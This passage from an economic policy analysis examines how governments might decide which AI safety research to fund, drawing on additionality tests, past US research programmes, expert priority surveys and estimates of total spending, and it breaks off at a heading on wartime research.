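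Takalo and colleagues, in a paper for the Bank of Finland, found that grants are less likely to increase the size of a project when its spillovers are large. They concluded that the connection between additionality, the extra spending a grant causes, and social welfare may not be straightforward. A funder that chose only the projects whose budgets would grow most could miss some of the projects that benefit other people most.

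The formula also leaves out the cost of applying. If ten teams each spend £20,000 on proposals for one grant, the total is £200,000, a third of the expected gain from project A. The 2013 Finnish study found that application costs were low on average. But in their other analysis, Takalo and colleagues found that subsidies slightly reduced welfare once application costs were included, whereas tax credits raised it by 1%.

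### What are the results worth?

Most of the value of AI safety research usually comes from preventing harm. A project that reduces the chance of a £10 billion accident by one in a thousand is worth £10 million. If it reduces the chance by one in ten thousand, it is worth £1 million. It would be very difficult to know in advance which reduction is right, so estimates of value could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

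The Green Book suggests that officials who lack a precise estimate can work out a switching value, which is the value of one assumption at which a proposal stops being worthwhile. They can then ask whether the real value is likely to leave the proposal worthwhile.

For instance, if there is a 90% chance that a company would do project A and publish the results, A must be worth at least £4 million to justify public funding, and £25 million to do as much good as B. If A's value lies in preventing an accident that would cost £10 billion, it must reduce the chance of that accident by at least one in 2,500 to justify funding, and by one in 400 to match B. An expert who couldn't give an exact estimate might still be confident that the reduction would fall between the two.

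The Green Book also requires officials to correct for optimism by raising their estimates of cost and time and lowering their estimates of benefits, preferably by the average error in forecasts for similar projects. A new field has few old forecasts to check, so this correction will involve some guesswork. The Green Book also warns that the usual ranges around an estimate often miss rare disasters, such as pandemics. This could be a serious problem for AI safety research if much of its value comes from making such disasters less likely.

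The discount rate also matters. British officials reduce the value of most benefits by 3.5% for each year of delay during the first thirty years, but by only 1.5% for effects on life and health. A £1 million benefit thirty years from now is therefore worth about £640,000 today if it comes from saving lives, and £356,000 if it comes from preventing property damage.

A funder could start estimating how much society would benefit from a company's own work by looking at what the company has published about similar research, and how quickly. If the funder expects the company to keep a technique secret, the company's share of AI users is a reasonable first guess at the fraction of the possible benefit that society would get. This guess could be too high for some risks, because a criminal who finds that one company's model is well protected may use another. Protecting 40% of users could therefore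 prevent much less than 40% of the harm.

### The British Treasury's rules

Parts of the externality test are already official policy in Britain. The Green Book requires a case for change, which should explain why businesses, households and charities can't achieve the same result themselves. It lists externalities and public goods among the possible reasons, along with others such as reducing inequality.

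Officials then have to compare every proposal with "business as usual", meaning what they expect to happen if the government does not go ahead, including what other organisations would do. They also have to separate additionality from deadweight, the Treasury's term for outcomes that would have occurred anyway. The guidance warns that an overly pessimistic account of business as usual will make government action look better than it is.

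Counting charities as possible funders could change the test's results for AI safety research considerably, given how much they already spend on it. Suppose that a charity has a 50% chance of funding project B, whatever companies decide. The chance that someone else pays for B then rises from 20% to 60%, and the gain from public funding falls from £2.1 million to £0.9 million. The gain may actually fall by less, because a charity that no longer needs to fund B would probably spend the money on other research with public benefits.

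"Displacement" has two meanings here. Jaffe used it for crowding out, where public money replaces private money. In the Green Book, it means that an improvement in one place comes at the expense of another, as when businesses move from a neighbouring town to get a subsidy. Officials are supposed to assume full displacement of jobs unless they have compelling evidence against it. If a new safety laboratory hires twenty researchers, they should therefore assume that all twenty left other jobs. The laboratory's benefit is then the research it produces minus what those researchers would have produced elsewhere.

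The Treasury also limits how officials may use the results of these calculations. They may compare ratios of benefits to costs only between proposals with the same objective. For example, they could compare two projects that aim to prevent AI-assisted cyberattacks, but not a safety project and a new road. They also may not reject a proposal just because its ratio falls below some threshold, since it may have important benefits that nobody can express in money. The guidance gives national security as an example.

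Except for foreign aid, British officials normally count only benefits to UK residents, a rule that fits AI safety research badly. A safety project that costs £5 million and is worth £100 million to the world would fail a British appraisal if only £3 million of that value went to UK residents. If no country received more than £5 million of the benefits, every government that followed the same rule would refuse to pay for the project alone.

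## Programmes that funded only what industry would not

The Advanced Technology Program (ATP), the scheme Jaffe was advising, applied a version of the externality test to thousands of proposals between 1990 and 2007. Congress set it up to share the cost of industrial research that was too risky, or too useful to other companies, for one company to pay for alone. It belonged to NIST, which now houses the American AI center. The law barred officials from funding research that companies would have done in the same period anyway, and applicants had to sign a statement that their proposals met this condition.

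### How the ATP chose projects

A company applying alone could receive up to $2 million over three years. Joint ventures could receive more if they paid over half the cost themselves. At first, officials scored proposals on five equally weighted criteria, such as technical merit and the experience of the applicant's staff. They began explicitly considering spillovers in December 1997, partly because of Jaffe's study.

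A 1998 revision of the ATP's scoring gave half the marks for technical merit and half for broad economic benefits. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notice of availability of funds* (2014), applicants had to estimate the returns to themselves and to others, and explain what the ATP's money would change. But the half for economic benefits also covered the company's sales plans, experience, commitment and management. Neither spillovers nor additionality had its own weight, so a project with small spillovers could make up for them with higher marks on other factors.

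Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), doubted that officials could apply these rules. GAO's *Federal Research* (1998) pointed out that spillovers are hard to identify even years after a project ends, and the ATP had to predict them before the project began. The rules also conflicted. Applicants had to show how they would protect their intellectual property, but the better a company protects its results, the smaller the spillovers and the less it needs a grant.

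Officials couldn't see much of what companies were already doing. GAO's *Advanced Technology Program* (2000) reviewed three completed projects and found that other companies had been pursuing similar goals at about the same time as each one. One $1.2 million grant paid for software to read cursive handwriting. In 1991, the year the grant began, Apple licensed a system for the same purpose from a Soviet company. Another grant went to Accuwave, which was trying to send more signals through each optical fibre. A competitor reached the market first, and Accuwave later filed for bankruptcy protection.

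GAO traced the problem to two sensible precautions. To avoid conflicts of interest, the ATP used reviewers who had no direct involvement in the research, so they knew less about who else was doing it. Companies also kept their work secret until they had patents. One reviewer knew of no company doing similar work, but thought there were probably dozens. A panel judging AI safety proposals would have the same difficulty, since the people who know most about AI companies' unpublished research are employees of those companies.

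NIST objected that the three projects used new technical approaches, even if their goals were common. This is reasonable, because a second method may work where the first fails. But it doesn't show that nobody else would have tried those methods, and three cases are too few to show how often the problem occurred.

In 1999 the chairman of the House Science Committee questioned whether ATP grants were replacing private money. According to SSTI, a technology policy group, Commerce Secretary William Daley replied that applicants had to give convincing assurances at several stages that they needed federal funding. But GAO's *Federal Research* (1999) found that the ATP had no database of its reasons for rejecting proposals. GAO therefore couldn't readily count the proposals rejected because the applicants could probably find money elsewhere, and the ATP couldn't easily check whether those predictions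 were right.

### What happened to the rejected projects

GAO's *Measuring Performance* (1996) surveyed by telephone every winner from the ATP's first four years, along with the "near winners", which had scored highly but were not funded. This is close to the comparison Jaffe recommended. Of the 28 near winners that were eligible and never got ATP money later, 14 went ahead with other funding, and 13 of those ran behind the schedule in their proposals. For about half of such projects, then, a grant would mainly have sped up the work.

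The winners gave similar answers about themselves. Of 89 winners, 36 said they would or probably would have gone ahead without a grant, 39 said they wouldn't or probably wouldn't have, and 14 were undecided.

The sample had only 28 projects, so the true rate for similar projects could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. The survey may also overstate how many projects would have gone ahead if the ATP had never existed, because a high score from its reviewers may have helped some near winners find other money.

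Some kinds of near winner were much more likely to go ahead than others:

| Near winners | Went ahead without ATP money |
|---|---|
| Project already under way | 12 of 14 |
| Project not yet under way | 2 of 14 |
| Had looked for other funding before applying | 10 of 13 |
| Had not looked | 4 of 15 |
| Single company | 11 of 19 |
| Joint venture | 3 of 9 |

Additionality was partly predictable: the simple rule that projects already under way would continue and the rest would stop was right for 24 of the 28. But this rule comes from looking back at a small group. It would also work less well once companies knew about it, because a company that wanted a grant could delay starting or keep quiet about having started.

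In 1997 the ATP began asking applicants how they had looked for private money, to help reviewers judge whether they needed a grant. But in GAO's survey, near winners that had looked for money elsewhere were more likely to go ahead with their projects than those that had not, perhaps because they were more determined. A failed search for investors was therefore weak evidence that a project would not go ahead without public funding.

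Only one applicant told GAO that the ATP had turned it down because the project would go ahead without ATP funding, and that applicant then failed to find funding elsewhere.

Feldman and Kelley, in *Leveraging Research and Development*, surveyed companies from the 1998 competition about a year after the decisions. Kelley worked at NIST, and the ATP sponsored the survey. Of the unsuccessful companies, 62% had not started their projects, 29% had started on a smaller scale, and 9% were working at the planned scale or above it.

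This suggests that the grants made more difference than GAO had found, but much of the gap may come from how the two surveys chose and counted companies. The 62% includes 49 companies that Feldman and Kelley could not interview because they had closed, or because the person responsible had left and nobody was continuing the work. Among the rest, about half had dropped their projects (either 46% or 55%, as the paper's counts are inconsistent). Companies that closed didn't do the research, but some might have closed even with a grant.

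Feldman and Kelley also sampled all unsuccessful applicants, not only those that narrowly missed funding, which would make the grants look more necessary than they were. Some companies may also have started their projects after the survey.

They assumed that the ATP had rejected the few companies working at full scale because it saw no need to fund them. If so, officials were predicting additionality rather well. But this assumption was hard to check without records of why the ATP rejected each proposal.

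Officials may have been better at recognising companies whose research would help others. Winners were more willing than losers to share their results, and 47% of winners proposed work in a technical area new to them, compared with 19% of losers. These features make spillovers more likely, although the survey didn't measure whether anyone else benefited.

The survey also found what Feldman and Kelley called a halo effect. Among companies that looked for further funding, 73% of award winners found some, compared with 33% of unsuccessful applicants. Winners still did better after the analysis allowed for company size, past fundraising and reviewers' scores. Feldman and Kelley concluded that an award reassured other investors. If so, a grant can attract private money as well as replace it.

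### Why Congress ended the programme

The ATP's budget depended heavily on who was in power. It started at $10 million in 1990, according to *Repositioning the Advanced Technology Program* in Issues in Science and Technology, and the Clinton administration planned to raise it to $1.5 billion. It had reached $341 million by fiscal 1995, when a new Republican majority in Congress began trying to abolish the program. From fiscal 2000 onwards, the House's original spending bills gave it nothing, according to Schacht's *The Advanced Technology Program* (2005). The program survived for several more years on smaller budgets.

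Opponents called the ATP "corporate welfare". They argued that companies should pay for applied research themselves and that officials should not choose between companies. Christopher Hill of George Mason University told a hearing in 2002 that the ATP's main problem was being at the centre of the dispute over whether government should support commercial innovation (AIP 2002). GAO's survey could not settle that dispute, because opponents could cite the half of near winners that went ahead and supporters could cite the half that did not.

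In 2007 Congress replaced the ATP with the Technology Innovation Program, which gave grants only to small and medium-sized companies and their research partners. The Congressional Research Service's *The Technology Innovation Program* says the new design seemed intended to avoid the complaint that large companies didn't need the money. The programme made 38 awards before Congress stopped funding it in fiscal 2012.

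Excluding large companies may have helped politically, but it was a poor way to improve additionality. In GAO's survey, near winners with more than 500 employees were about as likely as smaller ones to go ahead with their projects without an award. Bloom and colleagues later found that research by small companies also tends to have lower social returns than research by large ones.

Sources disagree on how much the ATP cost. GAO's Robin Nazzaro (2005) told a Senate subcommittee that it had funded 768 projects for about $2.3 billion by September 2004, but the Congressional Research Service puts federal spending at only $1.6 billion for 824 projects by the end of 2007. The higher figure fits better with GAO's earlier count of $1.5 billion for 468 projects.

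### ARPA-E and research that is too uncertain for industry

The 2007 law that replaced the ATP also authorised the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), which funds early work on energy technology. The agency's statute directs it towards advances that "industry by itself is not likely to undertake" when both the technology and the finances are uncertain.

This clause tests for additionality but not quite for externalities, because the reason for public funding is uncertainty rather than benefits to other people. It could allow funding for a risky new battery that would make its inventor rich if it worked, but might exclude a cheap, low-risk database that would help every battery company.

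ARPA-E looks for "white space", its term for technologies that neither companies nor other federal programmes are fully addressing. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) used case studies to examine whether projects met this standard. The agency was then about six years old, so the panel had only around three years of completed projects to study. The panel's chair, Pradeep Khosla, concluded that ARPA-E had made important contributions that probably would not have happened without it, according to The Independent's *Donald Trump’s plan to scrap key climate change research institute condemned*.

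Case studies can show whether anyone was visibly funding the same work. They are weaker evidence of what companies were doing in secret or would have started a year or two later.

ITIF's *ARPA-E* (2017), from a think tank that supports the agency, found that companies with ARPA-E funding raised more private capital than other clean energy startups. ITIF used this to argue that public money was adding to private money, not crowding it out. But the finding could also mean that ARPA-E chose companies that investors already liked, in which case some of its grants may have been unnecessary.

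A 2020 paper in Nature Energy by Anna Goldstein, Claudia Doblinger and colleagues compared 25 startups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with rejected applicants and with other clean energy startups. The funded startups produced more patents than either group. They also did better as businesses than the rejected applicants, but not significantly better than the other startups. So the grants may well have led to more inventions, though ARPA-E may also have picked the more inventive companies. The evidence that the grants made companies more successful is weaker.

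### Two studies of small-business grants

Two well-known studies of the Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR) seem to contradict each other. Under this programme, American agencies with large research budgets must reserve part of that money for companies with no more than 500 employees. Companies compete for a small grant to test an idea and can then apply for a larger one to develop it.

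Scott Wallsten's "The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D" (2000) used data from the early 1990s to estimate how grants affect companies' own research spending. Companies that do more research win more grants, so a simple comparison would make it look as if grants cause research. Wallsten therefore used differences in how much grant money agencies had available for each company's kind of research. A company can win more when its field has more money, which has little to do with how good the company is. Wallsten found that each dollar of grants replaced about a dollar of the company's own research spending.

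Sabrina Howell's "Financing Innovation: Evidence from R&D Grants" (2017) used three decades of applications for Energy Department grants. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition before they knew how many the department could fund. If it could fund two, the second and third companies might be almost equally good, but only one got a grant. Howell estimated the grants' effects by comparing companies just above and below the cutoff across many competitions. A first grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, from 10% to 19%. It also led to more patents and made the company more likely to earn revenue. The second grant, of up to $1 million, had no such effect on venture capital.

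Both studies could be right, because they measured different things. Wallsten looked at how much of their own money companies spent on research, while Howell looked at whether they later attracted investors, patented inventions and made sales. A company could cut its own spending by the full amount of a grant and still find it easier to raise money the following year.

They also studied different kinds of company. Wallsten's crowding-out result relied on data from publicly traded companies, whose research spending is the easiest to find. Such a company might cut its $2 million research budget by $150,000 after winning a grant of that size, but a new company with no money has no budget to cut. Howell found that the grants had the largest effects on the companies that had the most difficulty raising money.

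Wallsten's method depends on the assumption that the money available in a field affects a company's research only through the grants it wins. If agencies put more money into fields where companies were already changing their research plans, the estimate would be wrong. Even if the estimate is right, the grants may have let companies maintain research they would otherwise have cut, as Wallsten acknowledged. Howell's method needs fewer assumptions, but its results apply best to companies near the funding line and less to the highest-ranked applicants, which might have found investors anyway. Neither study measured the benefits to other companies or the public, so neither can show whether the projects passed the externality test.

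Howell also found that officials' rankings did little to predict later success among companies on the same side of the funding line. Officials were judging the quality of proposals rather than additionality, which is probably harder to judge. Because the rankings predicted so little, Howell doubted that the grants worked by certifying good companies to investors, as Feldman and Kelley had concluded about the ATP. Howell instead thought the grants worked by paying for prototypes, which gave investors something to assess.

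### Measurement and standards

A government can avoid some of these difficulties by funding work that a whole industry needs but no single company could easily sell. Gregory Tassey, an economist at NIST, called such work "infratechnologies". They include measurement and test methods, scientific data, and the technical standards that let one company's equipment work with another's.

Jaffe gave two reasons that companies would do too little work on infratechnologies such as test methods. First, the value of a test method depends on how many others use it, because buyers and sellers can compare results only if they measure the same way. A company that develops one alone can't be sure it will be worth much, and would have to persuade its competitors to adopt it. Second, many infratechnologies are tools for other researchers, whose discoveries create further spillovers.

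For this kind of work, officials can ask whether anyone could charge an entire industry for the result, which is easier to judge from outside than one company's private plans. Even if no one could, industry might still have funded the work, since companies often set up joint bodies to write standards.

NIST's work on encryption shows that a government may be needed to judge technical designs even when others are willing to produce them. In 1997 NIST began looking for a replacement for the ageing federal encryption standard. It received 15 eligible designs from companies and academics around the world, including one from IBM, and invited everyone to try to break them. A Belgian design won and became the Advanced Encryption Standard in 2001. It was much easier to find people to design a cipher than to find a neutral organisation that rivals would trust to compare the designs and choose one,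 and the same may be true of AI evaluations.

David Leech, Stacey Ferris and John Scott estimated the value of this work in "The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996–2017" (2018), a study for NIST. Counting only the organisations that answered their survey, they found benefits about 29 times the costs. When they extended the results to the whole American economy, the benefits came to at least $250 billion, or 1,976 times the costs.

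The larger figure depends on the survey respondents being typical of their industries. Both figures also depend on what would have happened without NIST. Companies could have kept using Triple DES, an older method that was slower but still secure enough for many uses, or they might eventually have agreed on their own standard. If that standard had come only two years after NIST's, NIST would have contributed two years of benefits instead of twenty.

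## Ranking research by importance and neglect

The ATP and ARPA-E looked for research that companies would not pay for. Most people who set priorities in AI safety start from the size of the problem instead. The best-known way to do this is to score problems on three factors: importance (how much good a solution would do), tractability (how much progress extra work would bring) and neglectedness (how little effort the problem receives now). Charities in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible, have used these factors since the early 2010s to compare causes as different as malaria and nuclear war.

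### How the three factors multiply

The careers charity 80,000 Hours popularised a version that gives each factor a unit:

- Importance = good done / percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved / percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources / extra pound spent

Multiplying the three cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra pound.

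Suppose AI agents will cause £10 billion of accidents unless researchers find ways to prevent them. Solving 1% of the problem is then worth £100 million. Researchers have £20 million to spend on it, and 1% more funding would solve another 0.05% of the problem. An extra £1 million increases funding by 5%, which solves 0.25% of the problem and is worth £25 million. If researchers already had £200 million, the same £1 million would increase funding by only 0.5% and be worth £2.5 million.

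If tractability stays the same as funding grows, each doubling of funding solves the same share of the problem, about 3.5% in this example. The first doubling costs £20 million and the next costs £40 million. Constant tractability is often a reasonable assumption because researchers tend to take the easiest opportunities first. The assumption fails when research has a high minimum cost. If the key experiment needs a £50 million computing cluster, the first £1 million may achieve nothing, however neglected the topic is.

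The framework can also miss crowding out. If a company responds to £1 million of public money by cutting its own spending by £900,000, funding for the topic rises by only £100,000, and the gain falls from £25 million to £2.5 million. A funder could correct for this by counting only the net increase in resources, but it would then have to predict what companies will do, which is also the hardest part of the externality test.

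### Why neglect is not the same as market failure

Some topics, such as whether AI models behave better when their servers are painted green, receive little funding because they are useless. Such a topic should score close to zero on the other two factors, but those scores are guesses, and a funder that sees neglect as a sign of a missed opportunity may guess too high.

Other topics are neglected only because they are new. Learning from human feedback was one in 2017, and its lack of funding then was a poor guide to what companies would do later.

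A well-funded research topic can still suffer from market failure. Suppose five AI companies each spend £20 million on defences against the same attack, and none publishes its results. Together they spend £100 million, but much of the work is duplicated and smaller developers learn nothing from it.

Bias can cause similar problems. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) point out that an AI company may have a reason to understate what its model can do if a dangerous result would bring it under stricter rules. They think companies may therefore invest too little in detecting hidden abilities, although some have worked on it. If those companies hired a hundred more testers, the topic would be less neglected, but the companies would still prefer reassuring results.

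How neglected a field looks also depends on whose spending a funder counts. *Trust Issues*, a Federation of American Scientists analysis of NSF grants, found that robustness received about 6% of funding and interpretability about 2%. Interpretability therefore looks more neglected at the NSF, but these figures don't include research at AI companies.

### The 2025 expert survey

The survey by O'Brien and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to rank AI safety research. They ran it for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank that also published Delaney and colleagues' map of company research. They divided the field into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written important papers in those areas. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of them rated at least one area. About half of those who described their background were academics, and only one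 worked mainly for a government.

Respondents rated about five areas each, and the instructions encouraged them to choose areas they knew well. They said how far they agreed with two statements, on a scale from 1 to 5. The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing over $10 billion of damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the average scores to get a "promise" score out of 25. These areas came top:

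| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | People who rated each factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3 and 4 |
| Testing whether models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 and 3 |
| Testing models for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 and 4 |
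| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 and 9 |
| Testing models' hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 and 4 |

Nine of the top fifteen areas involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring harm. Research on the theory of machine learning ranked near the bottom. Several areas of computer security scored well on importance but badly on tractability. For example, controlling access to AI systems scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues think such areas need larger, multi-year programmes, so a funder with $500 million might reasonably rank topics differently from one with $10 million.

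The promise score doesn't include neglectedness. The tractability statement partly covers it, because an extra $10 million usually makes less difference in a field that is already well funded. But the survey didn't ask what companies would do without the extra money. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies, non-profits and governments already work on dangerous-capability evaluations, but argue that the work is still underfunded relative to its importance. They may be right, but companies could soon spend more on it.

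The order of the top areas is also fragile. Forecasting ranked first, and all three people who rated its importance gave it a 5. If one had given it a 4, forecasting would have fallen to third. O'Brien and colleagues advise readers to treat the results as one piece of evidence among many. They left 29 areas out of the ranking because too few people had rated them. This may have removed some of the most neglected areas, since a topic with few researchers has few people qualified to rate it.

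The scores also don't measure amounts of good. The first area's promise score is 25% higher than the fifteenth's, but research on it may not do 25% more good. Two areas could both score 5 for importance even if research on one would save a hundred times as many lives. The survey therefore suggests which areas are better, but not how much better, and a funder would need to know that to weigh importance against additionality.

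IAPS has since cited the survey in its advice on the American government's 2025 research plan.

A ranking of risks would be even less useful for choosing research. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts about 24 risks, and the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm above 5% for every one. Even with pragmatic safety measures, they put it above 10% for five, including inequality and unemployment. But economic policy might do more to reduce unemployment than any research on AI models.

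### The Singapore Consensus

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists research topics that scientists from competing companies and countries could agree on. A committee that included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark drafted the list from existing research agendas. More than 100 people from 11 countries, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, then discussed it at a conference in April 2025. The list has three parts: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after their release.

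The list covers most of the field and doesn't rank the three parts, so a government could cite it to support almost any technical safety project. This is probably a result of seeking consensus, because it is much easier to agree that a topic is worth studying than that it deserves less money than another.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), whose lead writers were Casper, Mindermann and Galeev, adds a fourth part on helping society cope with AI failures and misuse. It also highlights three urgent needs: dealing with a rise in misuse, making openly downloadable models safer, and testing and controlling AI systems that can undermine human oversight.

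It also identifies a problem where a lack of research may not be the main obstacle. AI tools that create sexual images of children or undress people in photographs do serious harm, but the science of preventing this is fairly mature. The obstacle is that companies have not adopted common standards and safeguards. A funder that looked only at the size of the problem might pay for more research when it should be trying to get companies to use what already exists.

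Both editions come close to the externality test when they discuss "areas of mutual interest", which are topics where competitors lose little by sharing their results, such as methods for evaluating risks. The usual comparison is with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but cooperate on safety information. Sharing would reduce secrecy, but it wouldn't settle who pays for the research. Each company might wait for another to act, like Bob and Sally with their radio station.

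### How the Alignment Project chose

*Our priority research areas*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), limits the institute's Alignment Project fund to two goals: stopping AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to, and designing systems that don't try. The fund received more than 800 applications, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

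AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out five criteria: proposals should be relevant, feasible, innovative and "actionable" (with clear outputs and a plan for getting people to use them), and the team should be likely to deliver. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) adds that successful applications had to pass all five. This is stricter than the ATP's scoring, which let strengths offset weaknesses.

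The five criteria don't include whether an AI company would do the research anyway. Applicants had to explain why their organisation needed the money, but a university team could need a grant to study something a company was already studying in secret. The innovation criterion helps only if reviewers know about the company's work.

AISI decides case by case whether to restrict publication, partly because some projects have commercial investors. These decisions would matter more under the externality test.

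AISI's smaller Challenge Fund does have an additionality condition. AISI's *Grants* asks for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding" and sets a limit of £200,000 per project. The ATP had a similar condition and found it hard to enforce.

The 41 proposals that the Alignment Project shortlisted but did not fund are close to the comparison group that Jaffe recommended. AISI could roughly measure additionality for alignment research by checking, a year or two later, how many of them had gone ahead and whether companies had done similar work. However, applicants who had help from AISI's researchers may have found other money more easily.

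### How much to spend in total

Economists have also tried to estimate how much society should spend on AI safety overall. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts with Covid-19, when the United States effectively gave up about 4% of its GDP, through reduced economic activity, to address a roughly 0.3% risk of death. Many experts think the risk of an AI catastrophe over the next decade is at least that large. In one scenario from Jones's slides, someone uses AI to design an extremely lethal virus that takes three weeks to cause symptoms.

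A second calculation uses the value American policymakers put on saving a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. If the risk is spread over twenty years, spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, provided the spending works well enough. In Jones's full model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight.

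One per cent of American GDP is about $300 billion, more than 150 times what charities expect to give to AI safety worldwide in 2026.

If 4% of GDP was the right price for a 0.3% risk, a 1% risk would justify about 13% of one year's GDP, or 0.7% a year for twenty years. Starting from the $10 million figure instead would justify about seven times as much. That figure is based largely on how people respond to small risks, for example by demanding extra pay for dangerous work, so it may not apply to a risk that would cost more than a year's income to avoid.

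Jones's higher figure also depends on how much risk the money would remove. If spending 5% of GDP a year reduced the risk from 1% to 0.9%, the benefit would be only a tenth of the cost. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models shifting computing power from an AI company's customers to safety research. In the main version of the model, this cuts a 25% chance of catastrophe to 14%, and a 75% chance to 51%. These results follow from assumptions about how well safety research works, and the model treats that research as a single activity.

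In March 2026, RAND, an American research organisation, analysed a $10 billion national programme without having to predict its benefits. According to Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026), the analysis tests whether a major investment in AI trustworthiness could be justified under a range of plausible assumptions about risks, benefits and costs. A break-even calculation finds the smallest benefits that would cover the cost, which is a switching value like the Green Book's.

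The table shows this calculation for a $10 billion programme. The disasters are illustrative, and the last row uses Jones's figure of $10 million per life and a population of 340 million.

| Disaster that the programme might prevent | Reduction in its probability needed to break even |
|---|---|
| $100 billion of damage | 10 percentage points |
| $1 trillion of damage | 1 percentage point |
| The death of everyone in the United States | About 3 in a million |

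Almost any useful programme passes the break-even test if extinction is a real possibility, but a programme has to be very effective to pass if the worst plausible outcome is a $100 billion accident. The test is good at showing which of these beliefs a decision depends on, but it can't show which is right.

Ten billion dollars would be a large increase for the American government, which spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025, according to CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*. A national commission had recommended $16 billion for that year.

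These totals don't show which topics need public money. Jones calculates how much it would be worth paying to reduce the danger, whoever pays. If AI companies spent that much themselves, the total would be reached without any government grants. A break-even analysis of a whole programme doesn't show whether its projects are well chosen or mostly replace company spending, unless it includes an estimate of how much of the work wouldn't happen without public funding.

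### Proposals based on commercial incentives

A few proposals start from what companies won't do. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote *Securing America's AI Future* (2025) in response to a White House request for advice on federal research. Although American companies invested about $109 billion in AI in 2024, CNAS argued that some kinds of research would remain underfunded. It recommended giving priority to research that informs policy, helps the government carry out policy, lacks commercial incentives "for prioritization or publication", or supports foundational AI research.

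The condition about commercial incentives is close to the externality test because it covers both whether companies would do the work and whether they would publish it. But CNAS doesn't say a project must meet this condition to qualify.

CNAS makes its best case for standards and evaluations, where the commercial payoff is uncertain and the government can offer neutrality, long-term commitment and access to classified information. The case for research that combines AI with biotechnology is weaker on these grounds, because CNAS mentions the commercial importance of faster drug discovery. CNAS also wants research that assumes AI will keep improving quickly, since that work would be most valuable if AI transforms society. This argument is based on importance, so CNAS uses both methods without explaining how to combine them.

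ARI, an American advocacy group, makes a broader case for research on AI assurance, or ways of establishing that AI systems are safe and reliable. It argues that the industry won't close the gap between current methods and the risks by itself, and that charities' efforts are too limited. As evidence that public money can help, it cites the National Institutes of Health, whose funding increased biotechnology patents without crowding out private investment. AI companies may respond differently from drug companies, however. And even if the market underfunds assurance as a whole, some assurance projects may not need public money.

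### When importance matters more than additionality

There is a good argument for ranking topics by importance even if the aim is to maximise the gain from public funding. If the value of research to society (*V*) varies much more between topics than the chance that a company would do the research anyway (*p*), a funder that looks only at *V* will usually choose well.

The table shows three invented projects that cost £1 million each, under the same publication and taxation assumptions as projects A and B.

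| Project | Value to society | Chance that a company would do it | Gain from public funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | £1,000m | 90% | £99.6m |
| Y | £100m | 50% | £49.2m |
| Z | £10m | 10% | £7.8m |

A funder that knew only the values would choose X, the best choice, while one that knew only what companies were likely to do would choose Z and achieve less than a tenth as much. If *p* is between 10% and 90%, the chance that public money makes the difference varies by at most a factor of nine, whereas *V* could vary by a factor of hundreds.

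Global health provides some evidence that differences in value can be this large. In "The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health" (2013), the philosopher Toby Ord compared estimates for 108 health interventions. The best did about 60 times as much good per dollar as the median and about 15,000 times as much as the worst.

But some of that spread probably came from mistakes. The charity evaluator GiveWell found errors that had inflated one of the most impressive estimates, for treating intestinal worms, roughly 100-fold. Estimates of how much an AI safety project would reduce the chance of a disaster are likely to be much less accurate, because health researchers can at least count deaths and illnesses. A funder that picks the project with the highest estimate will often pick the one most overestimated.

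Project Y would be the better choice if project X's true value were a tenth of the estimate, or if the estimate were right but the chance of a company doing X were above about 95%.

Companies may also be most likely to work on the most important topics. An accident that harms many people would be bad for the company responsible, so companies have some reason to prevent one. If this incentive is strong, a government that ranks by importance will keep choosing research that companies are about to do. Ranking by importance could still be a good way to narrow 105 areas down to ten, because the differences in value across the full list are probably large. It would be less reliable for choosing among those ten, especially if AI companies already had teams working on half of them.

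## Programmes that started from a public mission

The best-known public research programmes chose their topics by public need. Governments wanted to win a war, reach the Moon or cure cancer, and paid for whatever research seemed likely to help, usually without asking whether companies would do it anyway. Economists call this mission-oriented research. It resembles ranking topics by importance, except that politicians usually pick the goal and researchers then work out which topics it requires.

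### Wartime research

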